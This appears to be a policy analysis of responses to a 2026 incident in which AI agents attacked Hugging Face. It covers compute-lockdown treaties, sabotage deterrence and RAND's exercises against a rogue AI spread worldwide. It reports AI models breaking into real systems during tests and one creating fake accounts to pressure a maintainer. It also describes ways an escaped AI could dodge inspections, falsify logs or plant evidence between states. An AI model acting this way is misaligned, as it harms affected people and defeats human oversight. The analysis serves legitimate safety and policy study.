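The White House reacted cautiously at first. An official told Reuters on July 23 that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, was monitoring the situation. On August 4 officials met AI companies to discuss a framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of advanced models. The framework grew out of an executive order issued on June 2, before the attack. The order asked companies to take part voluntarily and to give the government access to their models up to 30 days before a wider release.

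President Trump's public position then shifted several times. On September 14, he dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). On October 4, he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

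It is hard to find a trend in these statements. Trump clearly took the subject more seriously in October than in mid-September, but he still rejected strong regulation in November. A task force could matter in an emergency if it knew whom to call and had the authority to act, but creating one does not show that it meets either condition.

In October the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry begun over the summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the commission wanted documents on incidents and safeguards. It later also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. On November 16 California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the Hugging Face attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times article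 *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

Both actions could make companies more careful and may reveal facts that the companies would have preferred to keep private. But they are poorly suited to an emergency. Lawyers took almost four months to file California's case after OpenAI's disclosure, and a court may take years to decide it. Fear of being sued could also make a company slower to disclose its next incident.

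### Talks between governments

The most important new arrangement between governments may be between the United States and China, which lead AI development. After a summit in Washington in late September, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) match closely, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". According to the White House, the two leaders had agreed on the American term, CBS News reports in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

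Neither the US nor China promised to limit its own AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and Wu wrote in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that it produced no major breakthroughs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its models. But on November 17, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that neither side had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert.

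Such a channel would help most if an AI had footholds in both countries, because either government might see only part of the problem. But neither could use it until one of them knew something was wrong. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face took about nine days from the start of the attack to realize they were investigating the same agents, even though they were in direct contact and on good terms. Rival governments would have more reason to hesitate, because a warning about an escaped model also reveals what the model can do.

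The next dialogue was due in November, and on November 24 Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("China-US AI dialogue: what should be discussed next", 2026) still listed it as scheduled for that month. In the article, Gilad Abiri proposed requirements for developers to meet before releasing a system. *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says* (Stan, 2026) reported a Chinese official's claim that the Asia-Pacific governments in APEC had agreed on safe AI use.

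Governments also coordinated in the opposite direction. In early September, all the G20 members, including China and Russia, backed an American approach to AI that relies on existing regulators (TechRepublic, *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*, 2026). So rival governments could agree on AI within weeks of a major incident, at least when the agreement required very little of them.

On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to negotiate the Manchester Compact. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among the compact's proposed terms. Incident reporting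 would be the most useful of these for a reset, if reports arrived within hours.

The day before Burnham spoke, the government's AI Security Institute warned in a letter that nobody knows how to make an AI model consistently do what its developers intend. The institute also warned that "there is no reliable evidence" that current techniques can make more capable systems safe (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before his speech. Even so, Britain will seek an international agreement before it passes its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*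 (2026).

### Further incidents and public opinion

Incidents similar to OpenAI's soon came to light at other laboratories. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their own models had also entered companies' systems during tests.

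A case at the UK AI Security Institute is harder to blame on a model's confusion about where it was. During a test in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* reports that when staff replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, uninvolved person did not make it attack less often.

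Some evidence suggests that alarm grew as these cases accumulated. By August 6, Lieu was citing the Anthropic and Meta incidents as reasons to pass his bill that year. In September, the state legislators referred to several kinds of misbehavior, including attempts to trick people into installing malicious software. California's lawsuit and Burnham's appeal came later still. Politicians would have had little reason to keep going if the public had lost interest by August.

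None of the later incidents led to a shutdown on the scale of OpenAI's in July. All were attributed to tests that had not been properly sealed off, so people may come to see such break-ins as a known problem with a known fix. The Kill Switch Act would also be hard to apply to these incidents, because each happened during testing.

Opinion polls do not show whether public concern rose after July. The bill's sponsors cited a poll in which 86% of the public supported a mandatory off switch, according to The Next Web. They cited it within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, so the pollster had probably done most or all of the interviews earlier. In October, the polling center AP-NORC published a survey titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, but it covered different questions, so the two results cannot be compared to measure a change. The polls do suggest that politicians already had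 public support for some restrictions before the incident. Such support is often shallow, however, and people who favor an off switch may care much more about prices or health care when they vote.

### Whether the response slowed development

Institutions moved fast by government standards. A bill appeared in two days, and the United States and China agreed on an incident channel in about nine weeks. American restrictions on gain-of-function research, by comparison, took years. OpenAI also postponed its largest training run, even though this put it at some disadvantage. According to thezvi, Daniel Kokotajlo had thought sensible action on AI was unlikely but became noticeably more optimistic after "Pacing the Frontier".

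On a less hopeful reading, very little of this restrained anyone. In August OpenAI was still holding back training and testing jobs for Astra, but in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on a test of real freelance projects, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or the earlier GPT-6 Astra. According to Faisal's account of the British institute's letter, OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, not counting their shares in the company. If that is right, the automation that worried the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" was well under way two months after they signed.

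Both readings can be true because they concern different things. A new channel or law can take months to prepare and still work quickly in an emergency. A reset depends on how quickly a shutdown follows the next alert, and nobody can measure that until another serious incident occurs. Preparation time does matter for pacing, because companies may train a more capable model during each month of negotiation.

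The November releases are also weaker evidence than they look. Companies had probably begun much of the work on those models before July, so a slowdown that started in August might not be visible until 2027. It would help to know when each company planned its major training runs and when it carried them out. If OpenAI made up its lost weeks by running the delayed jobs faster, the July attack barely delayed its progress. If models released in the first half of 2027 improve more slowly on tests that outsiders have used since before July, that would suggest the attack did delay progress, although progress can slow for many other reasons.

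If a company held back a finished model under an agreement while it could see a competitor's lead growing, that would be much better evidence that alarm had changed the industry's behavior than more declarations, which a company or government can sign without giving anything up. If staff recognize the next break-in during a test but let the evaluation continue, as OpenAI's staff did in June, the new bills and channels will not have mattered much, since a government can respond only to an incident it hears about.

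## Proposals to lock down AI computing

A compute lockdown would control the chips that every AI developer needs, so that nobody could use them for large training runs or unapproved AI systems. Most official reactions to the July incident targeted only a few companies. Supporters of a lockdown mainly want to stop companies from building superintelligence, but governments might also use one after an alarm to take computing power away from a misaligned AI.

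Advanced chips are easier to control than model weights because they come from a handful of factories, while anyone who has the weights can copy them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines they require. The most detailed plan for a lockdown, and the source of these figures, is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote the treaty and defended it in a shorter conference version in 2026. They want it to last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades, and they acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign it.

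### How a lockdown would work

Governments would first have to find the chips. They could combine sales records, satellite images, data on electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Countries would then gather these clusters into declared sites. Large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership. The owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

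Inspectors would monitor the chips at the declared sites. They could install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the work an operator has declared to see if the results match. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could block training while leaving existing services available. If inspectors could not rule out banned uses, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

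The draft also caps training, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

| Type of training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any other run above 10^22 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only approved methods |
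| Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |

The upper cap is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. MIRI would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

New chips would also need tracking from the factory to a declared site, and any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, also from MIRI, describes the simpler alternative of ending AI chip production altogether. Rival states could verify this easily, because they would only have to confirm that a few dozen very large factories were idle.

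The draft looks weakest at the last step, checking on other countries. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort and receive everything the treaty's technical body collected. A country suspected of cheating would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only if an executive council agreed to the inspection by consensus. The council's only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on spying, sanctions or force.

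### What could happen within days of an alarm

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates each measure by how ready the technology is. Inspecting data centers, tracking chip shipments and shutting down factories all rate "high", meaning no technical obstacle remains. Controls built into chips rate "low", as does any monitoring of personal computers.

The table below sorts the steps by lead time. The 120-day and two-to-five-year figures come from the draft agreement, and most of the other entries are judgments.

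| Step | Exists now | Possible within days | Needs months or years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Sales records; public knowledge of the biggest sites | Locating most large data centers | A register of all clusters above 16 H100s (120 days) |
| Gather them | Large data centers | Very little | Moving small clusters, perhaps after building space for them |
| Monitor or switch off | Operators' own controls | Switching off known sites | Chip-level controls that resist tampering (two to five years) |
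| Cap training | Laws that use training compute as a threshold | Ordering known developers to stop | Trained inspectors; a list of approved methods |
| Restrict production | Export controls | Ordering factories to stop | Tracking every new chip |
| Verify other states | Satellites and spies | Checking that the largest sites are dark | A treaty; agreed access for inspectors |

Almost every measure in the "within days" column involves switching something off. Anthropic carried out the June order in less than five hours, and a government with clear legal authority could probably shut down the largest data centers on its own territory about as quickly. Distinguishing safe uses from dangerous ones takes much longer. An early lockdown would therefore block many safe uses too, and officials would face pressure from the first day to make exceptions.

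They could not avoid this by shutting down only the leading AI companies. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest belonged to or served many other organizations.

The draft's 120 days would be far too long in an emergency, because footholds that double every 30 days would grow 16-fold in that time. MIRI also describes a staged version in which countries declare sites with more than 100,000 H100s in the first ten days and sites with more than 10,000 in the next 30. This would bring the largest sites under control sooner but give a dishonest government more time to hide the smaller ones.

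### Chips in unknown places

A hidden cluster matters only if it is big enough to do something dangerous. By the draft's calculation, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the 10^24 cap. The times below for larger clusters are scaled from that figure.

| H100s at a hidden site | How easily governments could find it, according to MIRI | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
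| 16 | Hard | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | May be quite hard below this size | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

The row for 1,000 chips is worrying because intelligence services might not be able to find a site that size, and it could break the draft's cap in under two weeks. Scher and colleagues raise a related objection to plans that track only newly made chips. New production will soon dwarf the existing stock, but the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world total.

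Smuggling makes AI chips hard to count. PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) that Huang now believes smugglers are moving computers that contain Nvidia chips. Nvidia has a commercial reason to play smuggling down, so the admission is fairly credible. Governments therefore cannot rely on sales records alone. His statement does not establish how many chips are missing, but a few thousand in one place would be enough to matter.

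The draft deliberately exempts clusters of 16 H100s or fewer, along with nearly all personal computers. One such cluster can do little training, but a hundred working together could reach the cap in about a week. The draft therefore bans research on training methods that work across scattered sites. It also treats chips in different places as one cluster if they are working on a shared task. To enforce this rule, inspectors would have to detect the shared task, and someone running it would presumably disguise the traffic.

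### How better algorithms weaken a fixed cap

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so the same hardware could do about 36 times as much after two years. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year, which gives a ninefold gain over two years.

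Even the lower rate of efficiency gains, threefold a year, is a serious problem for the draft, which set its 10^24 FLOP cap in 2025 to stay just below DeepSeek-V3. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 would achieve about as much as a run of 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP in August 2025, which is more than DeepSeek-V3 took. At sixfold a year, it would match a run of about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

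An international agency could respond by lowering the cap, as Anthony Aguirre proposes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). MIRI's draft would let the head of its technical body lower it immediately for 30 days. But if the cap had to fall sixfold each year, it would be about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP after two years, and 16 unmonitored H100s could do that much computation in three weeks. The limit on cluster size would also have to shrink, until it covered ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

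These calculations may overstate the problem for small training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale. In his invented example, one technique raises efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A cap that keeps all runs small would deny developers much of the benefit of such improvements.

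Patel and Han (2026) provide some direct evidence about small runs in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They combined the published training recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient over six years, or 1.9 times as efficient each year.

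| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the same hardware does after two years | Time until one H100 does what 16 did |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han's small runs) | 3.5 times as much | 4.4 years |
| 3-fold (used by Scher and colleagues) | 9 times as much | 2.5 years |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 36 times as much | 1.5 years |

The true rate under a lockdown could be lower than any of these, because the draft would also ban most research into better training methods. It could also be higher, because Patel and Han tested only publicly known methods and only the first stage of training. Most of the gains they measured came from data, which suggests that a research ban would have to cover datasets as well as algorithms.

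MIRI's draft rests on an assumption that no longer holds in 2026. In August 2025, it seemed to MIRI that existing AIs could not speed up AI research much just by running, so controlling training was enough. AI now does a growing share of the leading companies' research, so a lockdown that let these models keep running could leave them free to look for efficiency gains that would undermine the lockdown. Scher and colleagues accept that once AI can automate much of its own development, governments must also control how people use existing models, which would be more invasive.

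### Training compute as a measure of danger

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed figures that cast further doubt on training caps. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. California and New York use 10^26 as a threshold in their AI safety laws. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has argued for a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects that change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

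Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, gave the reasons in a post the same day. Better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capability, so the compute that goes into a model is a poor guide to what the model can do. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even without slowing its own research.

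*backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) called Kaplan's claim "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another user replied that "most" Claude models may not include the largest ones, such as Fable and Mythos. Kaplan's claim is a strong argument against writing 10^26 into a treaty. But the cap in MIRI's draft is a hundred times lower, at 10^24, and the claim does not show that anyone could stay at the frontier with runs of that size.

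Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments and for generating training data. The draft's definition of a training run covers only computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so it would not count the compute an older model uses to write training data for a new one. Inspectors would do better to watch a developer's total compute use as well as the size of its largest run.

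In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a different measure: pretraining loss, the error that remains as a model learns to predict text in the first stage of training. He proposed that companies agree on limits for this loss, and that no company go below a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but listed three drawbacks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

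One problem with limiting pretraining loss is that it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. 机器之心 gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than the company's o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's index of overall capability (137 against 149). A limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers don't pay for a low loss. And a limit on pretraining might push developers toward heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because a mistake in the rewards can teach a model to misbehave.

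Any fixed limit on loss would also have been hard to set in advance. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Progress in capability did not speed up nearly as much, which supports Kaplan's point that loss and capability do not move together.

Kaplan would track several measures, including tests of finished models and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test models before release. He also supports a waiting period before a company uses a new model for its own research. Anthropic's chief executive had announced on November 30 that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. That was one company's voluntary decision, and it needed no measure that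 a competitor could check.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes cutting the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable, for example from 66% to 20%. The company would log all the work its chips do, and could use the rest of its compute to serve customers or study safety. Dean and Larsen admit that basic logs would be too easy to falsify, but think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. The limit also requires a definition of capability research. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) favors a definition that restricts some harmless work over one that misses work that speeds up progress.

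This approach suits companies that want to slow down together, as the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" hoped to be able to do. It is less useful in an emergency, because a misaligned AI that had corrupted a company's monitoring might also be able to falsify the logs.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on the threat of sabotage rather than a treaty like the one MIRI proposes. A state would hold back from trying to build a dominant AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, the plan also includes export controls on chips and better protection for model weights and algorithmic secrets, to keep them from terrorists and other rogue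 actors.

Its advantage is that rivals need not trust each other or admit each other's inspectors. MIRI's draft also cites a precedent, in which the United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. But Iran's program recovered well enough that both countries bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, so a sabotaged AI program might recover too.

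Deterrence also requires a state to see what its rival is doing and to know when to act. An AI project becomes threatening gradually, with no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. If progress depends increasingly on algorithms, as Kaplan's figures suggest, satellites will reveal less of it. A state that fears sabotage may hide or bury its data centers, which would make them harder for anyone to shut down later. A state could also start a war by mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one.

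MIRI's draft treaty allows countries to seize or destroy AI hardware as a last resort, and it describes deterrence as central to making the treaty work. The attacking country would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat had gone, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The two plans therefore differ mainly on what should come before an attack. Under the treaty, a suspicious government can ask for an explanation within days instead of having to guess.

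Threatening a government does little once an AI has escaped its developer's control, because that government may no longer be able to stop it. A state able to sabotage data centers could still disable a foreign site within hours if the site's owner could not or would not act. But the owner might mistake this for an ordinary attack unless the two governments were in contact.

### Existing footholds and stronger successors

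A lockdown would reduce an AI's chances of building a stronger successor much more than it would weaken the footholds the AI already has. Switching off data centers stops only the copies running there, and removing the AI's other footholds requires different emergency measures.

A misaligned AI could also keep running in a monitored data center without anyone noticing. MIRI's draft lets companies continue using existing models, and its inspectors would mostly check for forbidden training. They might mistake a rogue copy running its own queries for a model serving customers. MIRI considers it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new AI than to verify that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous.

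The limit on cluster size has a similar weakness. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter takes one byte, so it could run on a cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored. But such a cluster could run far fewer agents than a large data center. If Crawley and Tanaka are right about a critical population size, cutting agents off from large data centers might be enough to make their population dwindle.

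The effect on an AI's ability to train successors would be much stronger. With 16 H100s, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 200 years, unless the AI found much better algorithms. It could still modify itself on a smaller scale, since 10^23 FLOP of further training would take about 73 days on the same cluster. At declared sites, two rival governments would examine the code and data for every run above 10^22 FLOP to look for treaty violations, which would also make it harder for an AI to secretly tamper with the next model's training.

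In the simple model of regrowth, a lockdown therefore mostly lengthens the doubling time and removes few copies at the start. That gives people more time to search for the remaining copies. If governments lifted the lockdown after two years without finding them all, the surviving copies could compete for chips again, and chips might by then be several times as powerful.

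## RAND's studies of a rogue AI already spread across the internet

Governments can lock down the chips they know about, but an AI that has already copied itself onto thousands of unknown machines would be much harder to remove. RAND, an American policy research organization, has studied this case in an exercise for officials and analysts and in a technical paper on last-resort responses. Its researchers define a rogue AI as one that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend.

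### The "Robot Insurgency" exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions that RAND held over two months from spring 2025. A different group faced the same crisis in each session, and 50 people played in all. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only one of the 12 players in the third group was an official, but everyone in the fourth was.

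The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security advisor. Each session lasted two hours and needed no preparation.

In the first turn, players learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power networks. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. The second turn was set a week later, after investigators had confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through machines around the world and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

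This news turned a problem of retaliation and defense into one of containment. In all four sessions, players wanted to attack the rogue AI but did not know how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players in every session also agreed that the United States would need help from other countries, including China. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far.

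### Why players needed to know who was attacking

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would need China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China near Taiwan while asking it to cooperate closely in an emergency.

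A government that mistook a rogue AI for a Chinese attack would alienate the country whose help it most needed, and might start a war. If it mistook a Chinese attack for a rogue AI, it might share details of its defenses with China. An AI that understood this could plant evidence against a rival state, because a quarrel between the two governments would give it more time.

Players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible for the attacks. These included strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Such measures matter because officials would be under the most pressure while they still knew very little. Players who were unsure whether more attacks were coming leaned toward more aggressive action.

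Attribution involves several questions, which investigators may answer at different times. In July 2026 Hugging Face concluded within about five days that AI agents had attacked it, but it took longer to learn that they were OpenAI's. Officials would also want to know whether somebody had ordered the attack. In the exercise, players learned within a week that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, which seems optimistic if an AI was trying to hide its role. They did not learn whose agents these were, and still wanted ways to find that out and to tell whether the attack was an accident.

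### What the players lacked

In every session, players wanted to switch off only the machines most at risk. They doubted that the government could do this, or even knew which machines were vulnerable. Private companies own most of the relevant systems, and many robots come from abroad. Some players thought the off switches would have to be physical, because an AI that had taken over a machine could disable a software switch.

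They also wanted a team that could analyze an unfamiliar AI very quickly. Most people with the necessary skills work for AI companies, and the government would depend on the owners of infected networks to learn what the AI was doing. Other gaps included communications that the AI could not compromise, backup systems for food, finance and health care, and ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis.

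Players in all four sessions asked for a back channel to China that both sides had set up in advance. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 could become one if they staff it and agree on what an alert requires.

Players had disagreements that better equipment would not resolve. In two sessions, they argued about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, since civilians might also destroy equipment needed for recovery. In every session, at least some players wanted to keep developing AI quickly because they expected to need it for cyber defense. Such rapid development would conflict with a compute lockdown.

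The exercise is better evidence of what officials would ask for than of what would work. RAND wrote the second turn in advance, so nothing the players did in the first could stop the AI from spreading. All of them played American officials, so nobody decided how China or the AI would react. RAND also deliberately emphasized loss of control when it designed the scenario, and its analysts used notes to judge which issues had mattered most. The players' view that a response might be nearly impossible therefore partly reflects the scenario they were given.

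The players' complaints about missing capabilities deserve more weight, since some of them had held senior government posts and would know roughly what the government can do. RAND planned to run the exercise again and give players some of these capabilities, which would better test whether they help. It has continued the wider series, and *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games about economic disruption from AI.

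### A nuclear pulse

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts, including the electromagnetic pulse that players suggested. Vermeer, who also worked on the exercise, considered only measures that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He left out local steps, such as cutting the power to a data center. His pessimism therefore applies to an AI that has already spread worldwide and is weak evidence about smaller outbreaks.

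A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces a very brief, intense electromagnetic pulse that can create damaging voltages in wires and circuits over a wide area. At its strongest, about 50,000 volts per meter, the pulse would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimeter long, and more in longer wires. Even 500 volts could permanently damage small electronic components.

Buildings would protect many of the machines that matter most. Windowless metal siding reduces the pulse about tenfold, so the same small antenna would pick up only about 50 volts. Large data centers may get similar protection from their ordinary construction, and some have shielding designed for such a pulse. Vermeer does not think anyone could know, without setting off a pulse, how much equipment would fail.

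The number of warheads needed is another obstacle. One explosion would produce a field above 75% of its maximum strength over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions, with pauses of unknown length between them for the atmosphere to recover. A surviving AI could use those pauses to move.

The pulse would do people enormous damage. It could destroy much of the electrical grid, along with the computers and telephones they would need to organize any further response. If the AI had shielded robots or good backups, it might recover before people did. Countries under the explosions would also have reason to think that a nuclear attack had begun, and could retaliate. Vermeer therefore doubts that the option is viable, even against an AI that threatens human survival.

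### Shutting down the internet

The purpose of a global internet shutdown would be to stop a rogue AI from making more copies of itself and to keep existing copies from coordinating. The internet has no master switch, so Vermeer examined several ways to disrupt it.

The first method targets routing. The internet consists of many separate networks, which tell each other which addresses they can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. The second method targets the domain name system, the directory that turns a website's name into the numerical address that computers use. The third and most direct method is to disconnect the undersea cables and the exchange points where networks physically meet.

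| Method | What the United States would need | How an AI might still communicate |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw routes | Control of nearly all the largest backbone companies, most of them probably foreign | Routes through smaller or private networks |
| Shut down the name directory | Control of the 12 organizations that run its root servers, nine of them American | Numerical addresses, or saved copies of the directory |
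| Disconnect cables and exchange points | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites around the world | Satellites, private cables and links within countries |

The directory is probably the easiest target, since the other three organizations are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But most lookups would keep working for about a day after it went down, and a capable AI could do without it. Losing it would affect people far more, because they rarely know a website's numerical address.

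Physical disconnection would be more robust, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer considers complete disconnection impossible in the time available. Partial disconnection is more plausible, because a few places carry a large share of the traffic. By one estimate, data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, handled 50% to 70% of internet traffic in 2016. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic.

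A partial shutdown that slowed connections would hinder the AI's replication much more than its coordination. One model that Air and colleagues used in their replication tests takes up about 119 gigabytes. Copying it would take about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, but more than 26 hours at 10 megabits per second. A stolen password or a short plan would arrive almost at once even at the slower speed.

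Shutting down the internet would immediately disrupt banks, emergency services, traffic control, factories and armed forces, which all depend on it. People hunting for copies of the AI would also have to coordinate without the internet, and any copies they missed would still be there when service was restored.

### Sending AI against the rogue AI

Vermeer's remaining option is to fight the AI with software. One version, which his colleague Edward Geist calls "digital vermin", would spread from machine to machine and use up computing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. The other, a "hunter/killer AI", would find and delete copies of the rogue AI.

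Both tools would have to break into computers and keep running there. If the rogue AI can do this, people can probably build something else that can. A hunter would also have a large advantage, because its owners could give it whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. The hunter would not need to damage the power grid or cut off the internet.

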